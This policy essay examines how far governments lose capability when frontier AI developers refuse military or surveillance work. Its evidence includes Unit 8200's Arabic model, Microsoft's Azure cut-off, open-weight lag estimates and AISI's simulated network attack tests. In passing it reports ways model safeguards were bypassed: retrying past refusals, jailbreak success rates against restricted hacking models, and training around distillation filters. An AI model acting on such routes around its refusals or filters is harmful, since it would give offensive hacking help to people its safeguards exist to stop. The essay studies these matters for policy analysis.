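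It made little progress until the Gaza war began in October 2023. The army then called up reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, and they brought the missing expertise. Google told the reporters that its employees' reserve duty was not connected to the company.

The evidence that the project existed is strong. Three Israeli security sources confirmed it, and Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as its leader, had described it in a public lecture in 2024. Ori Goshen, a founder of the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on it as reservists. The army didn't answer specific questions.

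The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether the army had put it into service. They didn't report its size, any test results or whether the unit had started from an existing model.

The amount of training text suggests that Unit 8200 may have adapted an open-weight model. A source said the unit used 100 billion words of Arabic. Even at three tokens per word, that is 300 billion tokens, which is only 2% of Apertus's training data and close to the 200 billion tokens that Singapore's team used to adapt Llama. Unit 8200 could have trained a small model from scratch on that much text, or combined it with other material the source didn't mention. But if it wanted something like ChatGPT, adapting an open-weight model would have been the sensible choice, and the result would belong with the tuned military models rather than the state-built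 ones.

OpenAI's refusal probably slowed the Israeli army down, but it is hard to tell by how much, because the team would have had to solve the dialect problem anyway. The army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It is unclear whether OpenAI had changed its mind about the army or didn't control what Microsoft sold.

The intercepts gave the unit training text that the best commercial models had never seen, because transcripts of everyday spoken Arabic are scarce on the internet. Even a phone call between friends arranging to meet outside a school helped by showing how people talk. On this narrow kind of work, a state's model might do better than the commercial model it was refused.

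A state-built model might not need to be more accurate for an agency to use it. Israel's Unit 8200 already had smaller language models that transcribed and translated calls and, according to two sources, helped the army find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation. Intelligence sources told reporters that, in the West Bank, they were less concerned about the accuracy of these models than about how many arrests the models made possible, since a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone. One said that a commander sometimes just wanted to reach a hundred arrests a month. If a company refuses to help an agency in the hope that the agency's own tool will be too inaccurate to use, the agency might use it anyway.

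### Microsoft's withdrawal from Unit 8200

The unit also stored large numbers of Palestinian phone calls in a separate area of Azure from 2022, according to Guardian reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*. Sources inside the unit described the project as "a million calls an hour", according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Officers could replay and analyse the calls. Azure reportedly also transcribed and translated intercepted material, and intelligence sources said the army used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

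By July 2025, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure servers in the Netherlands. Reason's *Israel used Microsoft to build a massive domestic eavesdropping system* (2025) calculated that this would equal 200 million hours of audio, though not all of it was phone calls. Leaked files suggested that Unit 8200 wanted to put 70% of its data on Azure.

The Guardian published its investigation on August 6, and Microsoft announced a review on August 15. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms prohibited the mass surveillance of civilians, and the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services. These findings make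 it very hard to believe the Israeli military's earlier claim that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data.

The cut-off covered specific subscriptions for cloud storage and AI. According to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025), the unit lost access to Microsoft's large-scale data processing, including tools for analysing data with AI. Smith didn't name the AI services, so it isn't clear whether the unit also lost access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft continued its other business with the Israeli military and its cybersecurity work for Israel.

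By then, however, the unit seems to have moved the recordings. The Guardian's sources, quoted by IMI (2025), a German group that monitors military policy, said that as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls left the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article. Microsoft could cut off its customer's access, which Anthropic couldn't do with Claude on classified networks, but it didn't disable the services until 50 days after that article, which gave the unit time to move the recordings.

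Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded when the Guardian asked about this, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. The data's removal from the Netherlands is therefore fairly well supported, but the evidence for its new location is anonymous accounts of a plan to move it there.

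Later reporting makes the move to Amazon more plausible. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* cited estimates that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in recent months, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The newspaper didn't say who made the estimates or where the intercepted calls had gone.

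Amazon and Google may also find it harder to refuse than Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract, and agreed to build data centres in Israel. Globes reported that people in the industry believed the two companies' agreements let the government collect data more freely than Microsoft's did and were difficult for either company to cancel. If that is right, Microsoft's refusal moved the work to suppliers with less power to stop it.

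Microsoft also tightened its own rules after its law firm, Covington & Burling, finished an outside review in 2026. The company promised a new anonymous channel for reporting concerns and stricter checks before it signs deals with security agencies. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that neither Microsoft nor the law firm looked at the military's data, which the company considered private to the customer. They used only Microsoft's business records. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. A cloud company can see that a customer is storing huge amounts of data and buying AI services, but it may need a leak to learn why.

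Unit 8200's case is closer to the refused use than anything the Pentagon has disclosed. Microsoft withdrew because of the mass surveillance itself, whereas the Pentagon moved work other than mass surveillance off Claude. Unit 8200 had to find another host and probably lost time and some useful software, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft's withdrawal ended the surveillance.

### What a government still needs from companies

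Unit 8200 could train a model on its own data and still depend on Microsoft's storage. A state that owns its servers avoids this problem, but it has to buy the equipment and find people who can run it.

In Lu and colleagues' survey, every model whose developers named their chips used Nvidia's, except Gemma 3, which Google trained on its own chips. Apertus used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in the main part of the Alps supercomputer, along with Nvidia's training software. Coles and colleagues' paper on the project has co-authors from Nvidia and from HPE, which built Alps.

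If a chip maker stopped selling to a government, the government could still use the chips it had already installed, but its next model could be harder to train. Installed chips also fail. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day, and more than half came from faulty chips or their memory. Without spare parts or the maker's help, the government would gradually lose computing power.

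The US government could probably overcome a chip maker's refusal more easily than a model developer's, because the Defense Production Act is better suited to demanding a standard product than to ordering a company to retrain Claude. The United States also controls exports of advanced AI chips, so it may refuse to let other governments buy them.

**Staff.** Few people have trained a large model, and private companies can pay them far more than a ministry can. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or years. They also note that governments can't buy good off-the-shelf software for the largest training runs, so their engineers have to build much of it.

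Some problems are hard to foresee. When the Apertus team checked which websites objected to having their text used, its requests came so fast that internet providers suspected an attack. The providers might have blocked the supercomputing centre's addresses, which would have disrupted other scientists' work. Engineers also had to write low-level code for Nvidia's chips because one part of the model wouldn't run with some software versions.

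Israel solved its staffing problem by calling up people who already worked for technology companies. The United States has no such draft, so the Pentagon would have to compete on pay or hire contractors. Any of these people might object to the work, as Google's employees did over Project Maven. If a team has only a few experts and two or three of them refuse, that could do as much damage as a company's refusal.

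Singapore trained its first SEA-LION model from scratch partly because the licence for Meta's original Llama prohibited commercial use, and the government wanted local businesses to be able to use SEA-LION. Looser licences on later models helped make it possible for Singapore to adapt existing models instead. Licences matter to governments that want to publish their models or share them with companies, but they restrain secret military projects much less. Chinese researchers, for example, built a military tool on Llama despite Meta's ban on military use.

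A government that uses open-weight models still depends on new releases to keep up. It can use an old model indefinitely, because a developer can't recall weights it has published, but Lu and colleagues note that a model that is adequate today may be outdated within a few months.

Singapore has accepted this risk with SEA-LION. The model's fourth version shrank from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region wanted something cheaper to run. The team decided that it didn't have to compete with the largest models, since other developers kept publishing better open ones. This works well as long as they continue, but if Meta, Alibaba, Nvidia and the rest stopped releasing weights, the team would eventually have to choose between keeping an ageing base model and returning to the full training runs it gave up after version one.

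## How far a substitute trails the best commercial models

A defence ministry that has lost access to the best commercial models is likely to care more about falling behind than Singapore's team does. Its substitute may be less capable than the models it lost (the capability gap). Staff may also have to wait while security officials approve the substitute and engineers install it (the access delay). Once it is installed, they may still lack the software that makes a commercial model useful, such as a link to their email or a program that lets the model do a job in several steps.

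A government can face a long approval process and poor tools even when the supplier is eager to sell, so these problems count as effects of a refusal only where the substitute makes them worse.

### Four months, or eight points

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model, found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days since then. It then averaged those counts.

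"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard, because an open model can meet it while scoring lower than the older leader it is compared with. Test results vary by chance, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from resampled results and treated the two models as level if the open one came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months.

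Epoch also measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, and compared it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. OpenAI's best score rose by about 1.1 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes about seven months. So four months is a low estimate even on Epoch's own data.

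These scores all come from the May version of the index.

| Model | Type | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Commercial | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Commercial | April 2026 | 156.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight, Chinese | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight, American | August 2025 | 140.8 |
| GPT-4 | Commercial | March 2023 | 126.0 |
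| Falcon-40B | State-built, UAE | May 2023 | 103.5 |

A government refused by one developer loses very little general ability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had been out for six weeks and scored 156.1, almost exactly the same as Opus 4.7. If every frontier developer had refused that April, the government could have used Kimi K2.6, which scored about 8 points lower. If it insisted on an American model and found nothing newer, it would have had to use gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 19 points lower.

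The comparison for state-built models relies on one from 2023, Falcon-40B. It scored 22 points lower than GPT-4, which came out two months earlier, and about 10 points lower than Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B, which came out that July. A single model that old is weak evidence of how far a state would trail today.

A lack of computing power need not keep a state that far behind. Training Switzerland's Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model that scored 148.2, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. A state team with as much computing power as the Swiss used could therefore train a competitive model, if it also had the data and experienced engineers to use that power well.

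### The lag on hacking tasks

The gap in the particular skill a government wants may be larger or smaller than general scores suggest. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put two recent Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

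The testers used two kinds of task. The first was a set of 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Some needed only a general technical background, while others needed more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each problem. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

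The other was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack by itself from start to finish. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the testers estimate that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. DeepSeek therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks, and the headline range seems to understate that lag.

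AISI gave less weight to the simulated attacks because it had few of them and couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. It also thought its results slightly underestimated the open models, because the testers had not tried to maximize their performance.

### Why test scores may understate the gap

A developer can improve a model's score on a public test by training it on similar problems, without making it much better at anything else. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

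Test results from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fit this explanation. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the open model nearly equalled its American rivals on some well-known tests and trailed far behind on others.

| Test | Open to the public | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
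| Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Repairing faults in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Turning a software flaw into a working attack | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test of software repair and by 36 on the program-rewriting test, which CAISI wrote and has not published. Z.ai had claimed that its model coded at a level between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

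Secrecy doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. GLM-5.2 scored only about half as high as GPT-5.5 on the test of building attacks, which is public. The mathematics test is too easy to separate current models. The gap seems wider on long, hard tasks, whether or not the developer could have seen them, and government work such as planning an operation is closer to those tasks than to an exam.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at about eight months. Epoch AI adds that leading companies don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than any index shows. OpenAI, for example, restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

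A lag in months is also a poor guide to what the weaker model can't do. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. When they gave it 41 real flaws in browser software, it never reached the most serious result, the ability to run code of its choice on the target. The best American models reached that result on an average of 20 of the 41. Still, Kimi K3 finished all of "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts, and only four publicly released closed models had finished it before.

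The tests may exaggerate the practical difference. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argued that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly. If so, an agency might lose little on ordinary software work by using them, even though the open models fail more often at the hardest problems.

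### Estimates from late 2026

The later figures don't show a steady trend. Epoch's first estimate of the general gap, published in October 2025, was about three months, and its estimate had grown slightly by May 2026. AISI's estimate of the cyber gap had narrowed by July, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October the best open model trailed by six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

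The most recent estimate of the lag depends on which country's models the government will use. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. An American agency that refused to run Chinese weights and had nothing better than Ergo would be almost twice as far behind.

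Agencies have been getting more open models to choose from. Nvidia and Reflection released new ones in October, after Chinese companies had led for most of the year (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*). In November, Mistral published the weights of its Large 4. That month, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*), so an open model can lead on a particular kind of work while trailing in general.

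All these estimates give the age of the commercial models that open ones have just matched, but a government refused today needs to know when an open model will match the commercial model it can't have. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### The wait for ChatGPT

OpenAI wanted to supply the Pentagon, but its model still took most of a year to reach ordinary staff. Vincent recalled that when the GenAI.mil portal opened with Gemini in December 2025, officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. On February 9, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it was adding ChatGPT. On June 16, OpenAI expected a launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT went live 203 days after the announcement, on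 August 31, the same day as Grok.

Security checks can't have taken all of those 203 days, since engineers also had to adapt the product and officials may have had more urgent work, including moving classified systems off Claude. But the wait was longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag, so the approval process limited this portal's staff's access to good models more than a four-month capability gap would have.

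In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. It's unclear from the first wait whether the Pentagon has to repeat the whole process for each new model or has mainly been approving the platform. If it has to repeat the process, its staff will always be using a model that is more than half a year old. Otherwise, OpenAI could bring in later models much faster.

An open-weight model can start running sooner because the government doesn't have to negotiate with a supplier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own cloud servers and dated its report July 8, 22 days after the model's release. A government can therefore install and assess a model in weeks. Approving a Chinese model for an analyst with access to secrets is much harder than testing it on an isolated server, though. If deployment takes longer, most of the wait comes from security approval, integration or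 other priorities.

### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

Staff who have a good model may still get little out of it. In September, an anonymous US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. A few months' difference between models would explain far less than this twelvefold gap.

The official blamed missing tools. GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model. The official also couldn't build agents, programs that let a model carry out several steps by itself, or use the system inside an email inbox.

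This is one person's estimate, and nobody timed the work. The official may do different jobs at home, where there are no sensitive files to protect. The comparison also mixes the effect of the model with that of the platform, since the official used Claude at home and GenAI.mil didn't offer it. A photograph with the article shows the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July, so other users may have had better tools. Another official found the portal useful enough to reject any work that staff hadn't run through AI at least once.

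If the account is even roughly right, a government could lose more from poor tools than from a refusal. A study of hacking tasks by researchers at Lyptus, reported by The Decoder, gives this some support. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that would take a person 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. The study also found that the length of task models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget had about the same effect as ten months of progress.

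A government running an open-weight model on its own machines can set a generous budget and connect it to any system its security rules allow. It would also pay less for the extra attempts. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the government would have to build or buy the agent software, and it could give a willing commercial supplier the same budget and connections.

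### What a united refusal adds

Suppose a commercial developer releases a model in January, open-weight models trail by four months, and the government takes six months to approve either kind. If the developer is willing to sell, staff can use the model in July. If every frontier developer refuses, the government waits until May for an equally capable open-weight model, then spends six months approving it. Staff get that model in November, four months later than if the developer had sold.

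In general:

added delay = open-weight lag + approval time for the substitute − approval time for the commercial model

When the two approval times are equal, a slow bureaucracy delays both routes equally and doesn't make the refusal any more effective. The four-month lag also doesn't grow from year to year. As long as open developers keep pace, each new level of ability arrives four months late.

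If only one developer refuses, the lag is close to zero, because a rival usually sells a similar model. The access delay is then zero if the government has already approved the rival's model, or the full approval time if it hasn't. The Pentagon was close to the latter case in February 2026, when Claude was the only model on its classified networks, so most of the seven months it needed to stop using Claude was probably access delay.

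If the length of the tasks that the best models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, a model six months behind the frontier can handle tasks about half as long as the newest models can, and one ten months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long. In the same example, if the newest model could do a ten-hour hacking job, staff with a willing supplier would have a model that could do a job of nearly five hours, and staff without one would have a model that could do a job of about three hours. The Lyptus researchers estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by 5.7 months, or one doubling.

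At the recent pace of progress, a four-month lag would equal 4 to 5 index points, but Epoch measured a gap of 8. Seven months may therefore be a better estimate of the lag, which would also raise the added delay to seven months.

| Assumption | Months until staff have the commercial model | Months until they have an equal substitute | Added by refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month lag, six-month approval | 6 | 10 | 4 |
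| The altered open model takes nine months to approve | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| The open model takes only three months to approve | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| The agency accepts only American open models, with a six-month lag | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| The gap widens, and the commercial model comes out a year from now | 6 | About 15 | About 9 |
| Developers publish no more open weights | 6 | No date, unless the state trains its own | No limit |

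An agency that retrains a model to refuse less has to test what else the training changed, which could delay approval by months. But it may not need to retrain the model. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards.

**A widening gap.** The row in the table assumes that open developers make only nine months of progress each year. At that rate, they would match today's best commercial model in a little over five months. Matching one released a year from now would take them more than nine months.

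**No new open weights.** Some developers already keep their best models closed. Meta, known for its open Llama models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A two-week delay hardly matters to a government, but a developer worried enough to impose one might withhold a more dangerous model altogether.

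If every developer did that, the weights a government already had would fall steadily further behind. At the recent pace of 1.1 points a month, a model that starts 8 points behind would be about 21 points behind after a year, nearly as far as Falcon-40B was from GPT-4. This would matter little for work the old model already did well enough, but its reach on hacking tasks would shrink to roughly a ninth of the frontier's.

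## Which refused tasks need a frontier model

An ageing open-weight model would keep sorting messages and summarising reports as well as before. These are fixed-level tasks, which any model above a certain ability can do well enough. Breaking into a well-defended network is a competitive task, because success depends on being better than the people and software defending it.

Suppose a fixed-level task needs a score of 156 on Epoch's capabilities index. This number is invented, because the index measures general ability, not fitness for a government job. Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 151.6 in April 2026. If open models improved on that score by 1.1 points a month, one would reach 156 in about four months, and the refusal would then no longer limit what the government could do. If the task needed only 145, Kimi K2.6 could already do it, and the government would only have to wait for security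 approval and installation.

In a competitive task, the capability required keeps rising as opponents get better models. If an opponent always has the newest commercial model, a substitute that stays 8 points behind is at a disadvantage, and the refusal matters for as long as that lag lasts.

The uses that developers have refused or restricted each include some work of both kinds.

| Use | Work that needs a fixed level | Work that depends on an opponent |
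|---|---|---|
| Bulk analysis of citizens' data | Sorting posts and matching records | Finding people who are trying to hide |
| Autonomous weapons | Hitting a target that is easy to recognise | Recognising targets that an enemy disguises |
| Offensive cyber operations | Breaking into a neglected network | Breaking into a network whose defenders use the newest models |

### The cost of reading a billion posts

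Suppose the agency with the bulk data adds a billion social media posts to its records of phone locations and card payments, and wants a model to mark the posts that discuss organising a protest. If each post is 200 tokens long, the model has to read 200 billion tokens.

AISI's July hacking tests give a rough idea of the price. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2. The agency's job is 2,000 times as big, so it would cost about $2,400 with DeepSeek or $92,000 with GLM.

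The DeepSeek figure is probably too low. A model attacking a network rereads much of the same text at every step, and companies usually charge less for text the model has already processed. The posts would all be new, so they wouldn't get that discount. Even at ten times the price, the agency would pay only $24,000. It could also run the weights on its own machines and pay for chips and electricity instead.

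This sum leaves out the cost of getting the posts and the much larger cost of handling mistakes. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the posts, analysts have 10 million false leads to check. At two minutes each and $50 an hour, that takes 333,000 hours and costs about $16.7 million. A model with a tenth as many false alarms would save the agency $15 million, so a refused frontier model could be worth far more than the difference in token prices, if it were that much more accurate.

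The agency has a cheaper way to reduce mistakes, though. It could run the 10 million marked posts through a second open model, which would cost about $920 with GLM-5.2 and would help as long as the two models didn't make the same mistakes. It could also skip the checking and accept the mistakes. Intelligence sources said Unit 8200's language models were useful for increasing arrests even when the models were inaccurate.

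Governments did a lot of bulk analysis before they had these models. The National Security Agency's mass collection of phone records didn't need a language model, and neither does matching phone locations to card payments. A language model adds the ability to read free text and to answer an official's question without a programmer writing a new search.

The Pentagon's use of Claude gives some idea of how capable a model must be to pick out Americans from their posts. Lauren Kahn told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and the magazine explained that it turned large amounts of unstructured data into readable intelligence. GLM-5.2, an open model, roughly matches GPT-5.2, which came out about two months before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. This suggests that open models can now do similar work, though the comparison is indirect because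 summarising reports on foreign forces is a different task.

### Weapons that already choose their targets

Some weapons selected their own targets decades before ChatGPT. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically. Israel's Harpy drone, from the 1990s, circles an area and dives into any enemy radar it detects.

These targets are easy to recognise. A missile flies very fast towards the ship, and a radar reveals its position by transmitting. Telling a fighter with a rifle from a farmer with a shovel is much harder, and Anthropic's doubts about reliability apply mainly to such decisions.

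A frontier language model may be the wrong tool for those decisions. A drone without a reliable data link is more likely to carry a small image-recognition model. Hegseth has announced a new command for developing autonomous weapons, according to KJZZ. But Kahn said the Pentagon's Claude wasn't connected to "effectors", meaning systems that could fire a weapon or otherwise act in the physical world.

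Besides helping officers choose targets before a drone takes off, frontier models might help engineers rewrite the drone's software after an enemy starts using decoys. The side that updates its software faster has an advantage, but there is little public evidence of how much a better language model would speed up that work.

How capable a model a weapon needs also depends on how many mistakes a commander will accept, since a government that can't get a reliable system may use an unreliable one.

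### Two simulated attacks

There is much better evidence of what a frontier model adds in hacking, because AISI has tested many models on the same simulated networks. In "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts.

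That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. Its Zero Energy simulation copies the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

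An attacker with Astra would have got into this network every time, while one who had to use Sol would have got nothing from it. Models can differ this much on a task even when their scores on a general index are only modestly apart. Money would hardly have mattered, since a typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

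The test was easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond, and AISI had turned off one of the Windows defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router fault also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported.

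OpenAI had restricted GPT-6 Astra before these results came out, and had warned that it could not rule out the model reaching its "Critical" level for cyber risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company would limit Astra's release because of its hacking ability, and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities.

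Everyone else gets a version that usually declines such requests. When OpenAI ran its own tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of them and Sol refused 59%. About one attempt in 12 still worked on Astra, so a government without special access might get some help from the ordinary version. But it would have to use OpenAI's servers, where the company could notice and close the account. AISI ran its tests with the cyber safeguards off, so its results don't apply to the ordinary version.

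### Whether open models have caught up

Open models have partly matched closed models' results on "The Last Ones". Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, three months after AISI reported Mythos Preview's first three successes, also in ten attempts. Chance could easily explain that difference, but Kimi K3's average of 17 steps was closer to Opus 4.6's than to Mythos Preview's. UK AISI and CAISI noted that the most capable closed models were by then finishing six or seven times in ten.

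AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. According to Fakti.bg, it thinks open-weight models with comparable abilities may appear in 2027, which would be four to 15 months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

Two companies compared open and closed models on other hacking tasks in late 2026. Vals tested how well models could attack simulated company networks (Mediafax, *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*). A Security, an Israeli firm, tested whether models could find flaws it had planted in web applications (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*).

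| Test | Best open model | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Vals, share of all objectives | DeepSeek, 73% | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, 81% |
| Vals, crossing from one company's network into another's | DeepSeek, 21 of 31 objectives | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, 27 of 31 objectives |
| A Security, share of planted flaws found per run | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 86% |

Open models seem to have caught up at finding individual flaws, but not at long attacks that combine many steps. In October, the AI security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, which was still the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

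Good software and skilled staff can make up for some of the difference between a weaker model and a frontier model. Metz reported in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of government agencies, banks and airlines. The contest tested Tenzai's whole system, so the win doesn't show that the model itself was the best available.

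Developers' filters may also make the gap in hacking last longer than the gap in other skills. A US official has accused Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that such copying would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at building attacks, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers and leave little to copy. If that is right, refusing the public's hacking requests also slows the progress at hacking of open models that a government might later use as substitutes. The filters don't stop a model from learning to sort posts this way, because ordinary answers demonstrate that skill. An open developer could also get around the filters by training a model directly on hacking problems.

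### What a lead is worth against a defender

Commercial models' lead of a few months in hacking protects targets only if defenders use it. Suppose the best commercial model can find a certain flaw in January and an open model can find it in July, a gap close to Barry's estimate of the cyber lag. If the target's security team has the commercial model and fixes the flaw by March, a government using the open model is too late to exploit it. If the team takes until October, the government has three months to exploit the flaw.

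AISI likewise describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but many take far longer.

Some evidence suggests that early access helps defenders. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American companies and barred Chinese ones. A study summarised in a social media post that Mediafax reproduced compared the 13 with 267 Chinese technology firms. The 13 disclosed about 36 more flaws per firm each month than expected, on a base of 29, a gain of about 120%. But Anthropic had chosen the companies, and the gain fell to about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. The study also measured only disclosed flaws, not prevented attacks.

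A refusal protects neglected networks much less. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it has been given network access. If the agency with the bulk data wanted to read the email of a small protest group with an old, unpatched server, it probably wouldn't need Astra. Some offensive hacking is therefore a fixed-level task, and open models can already do part of it.

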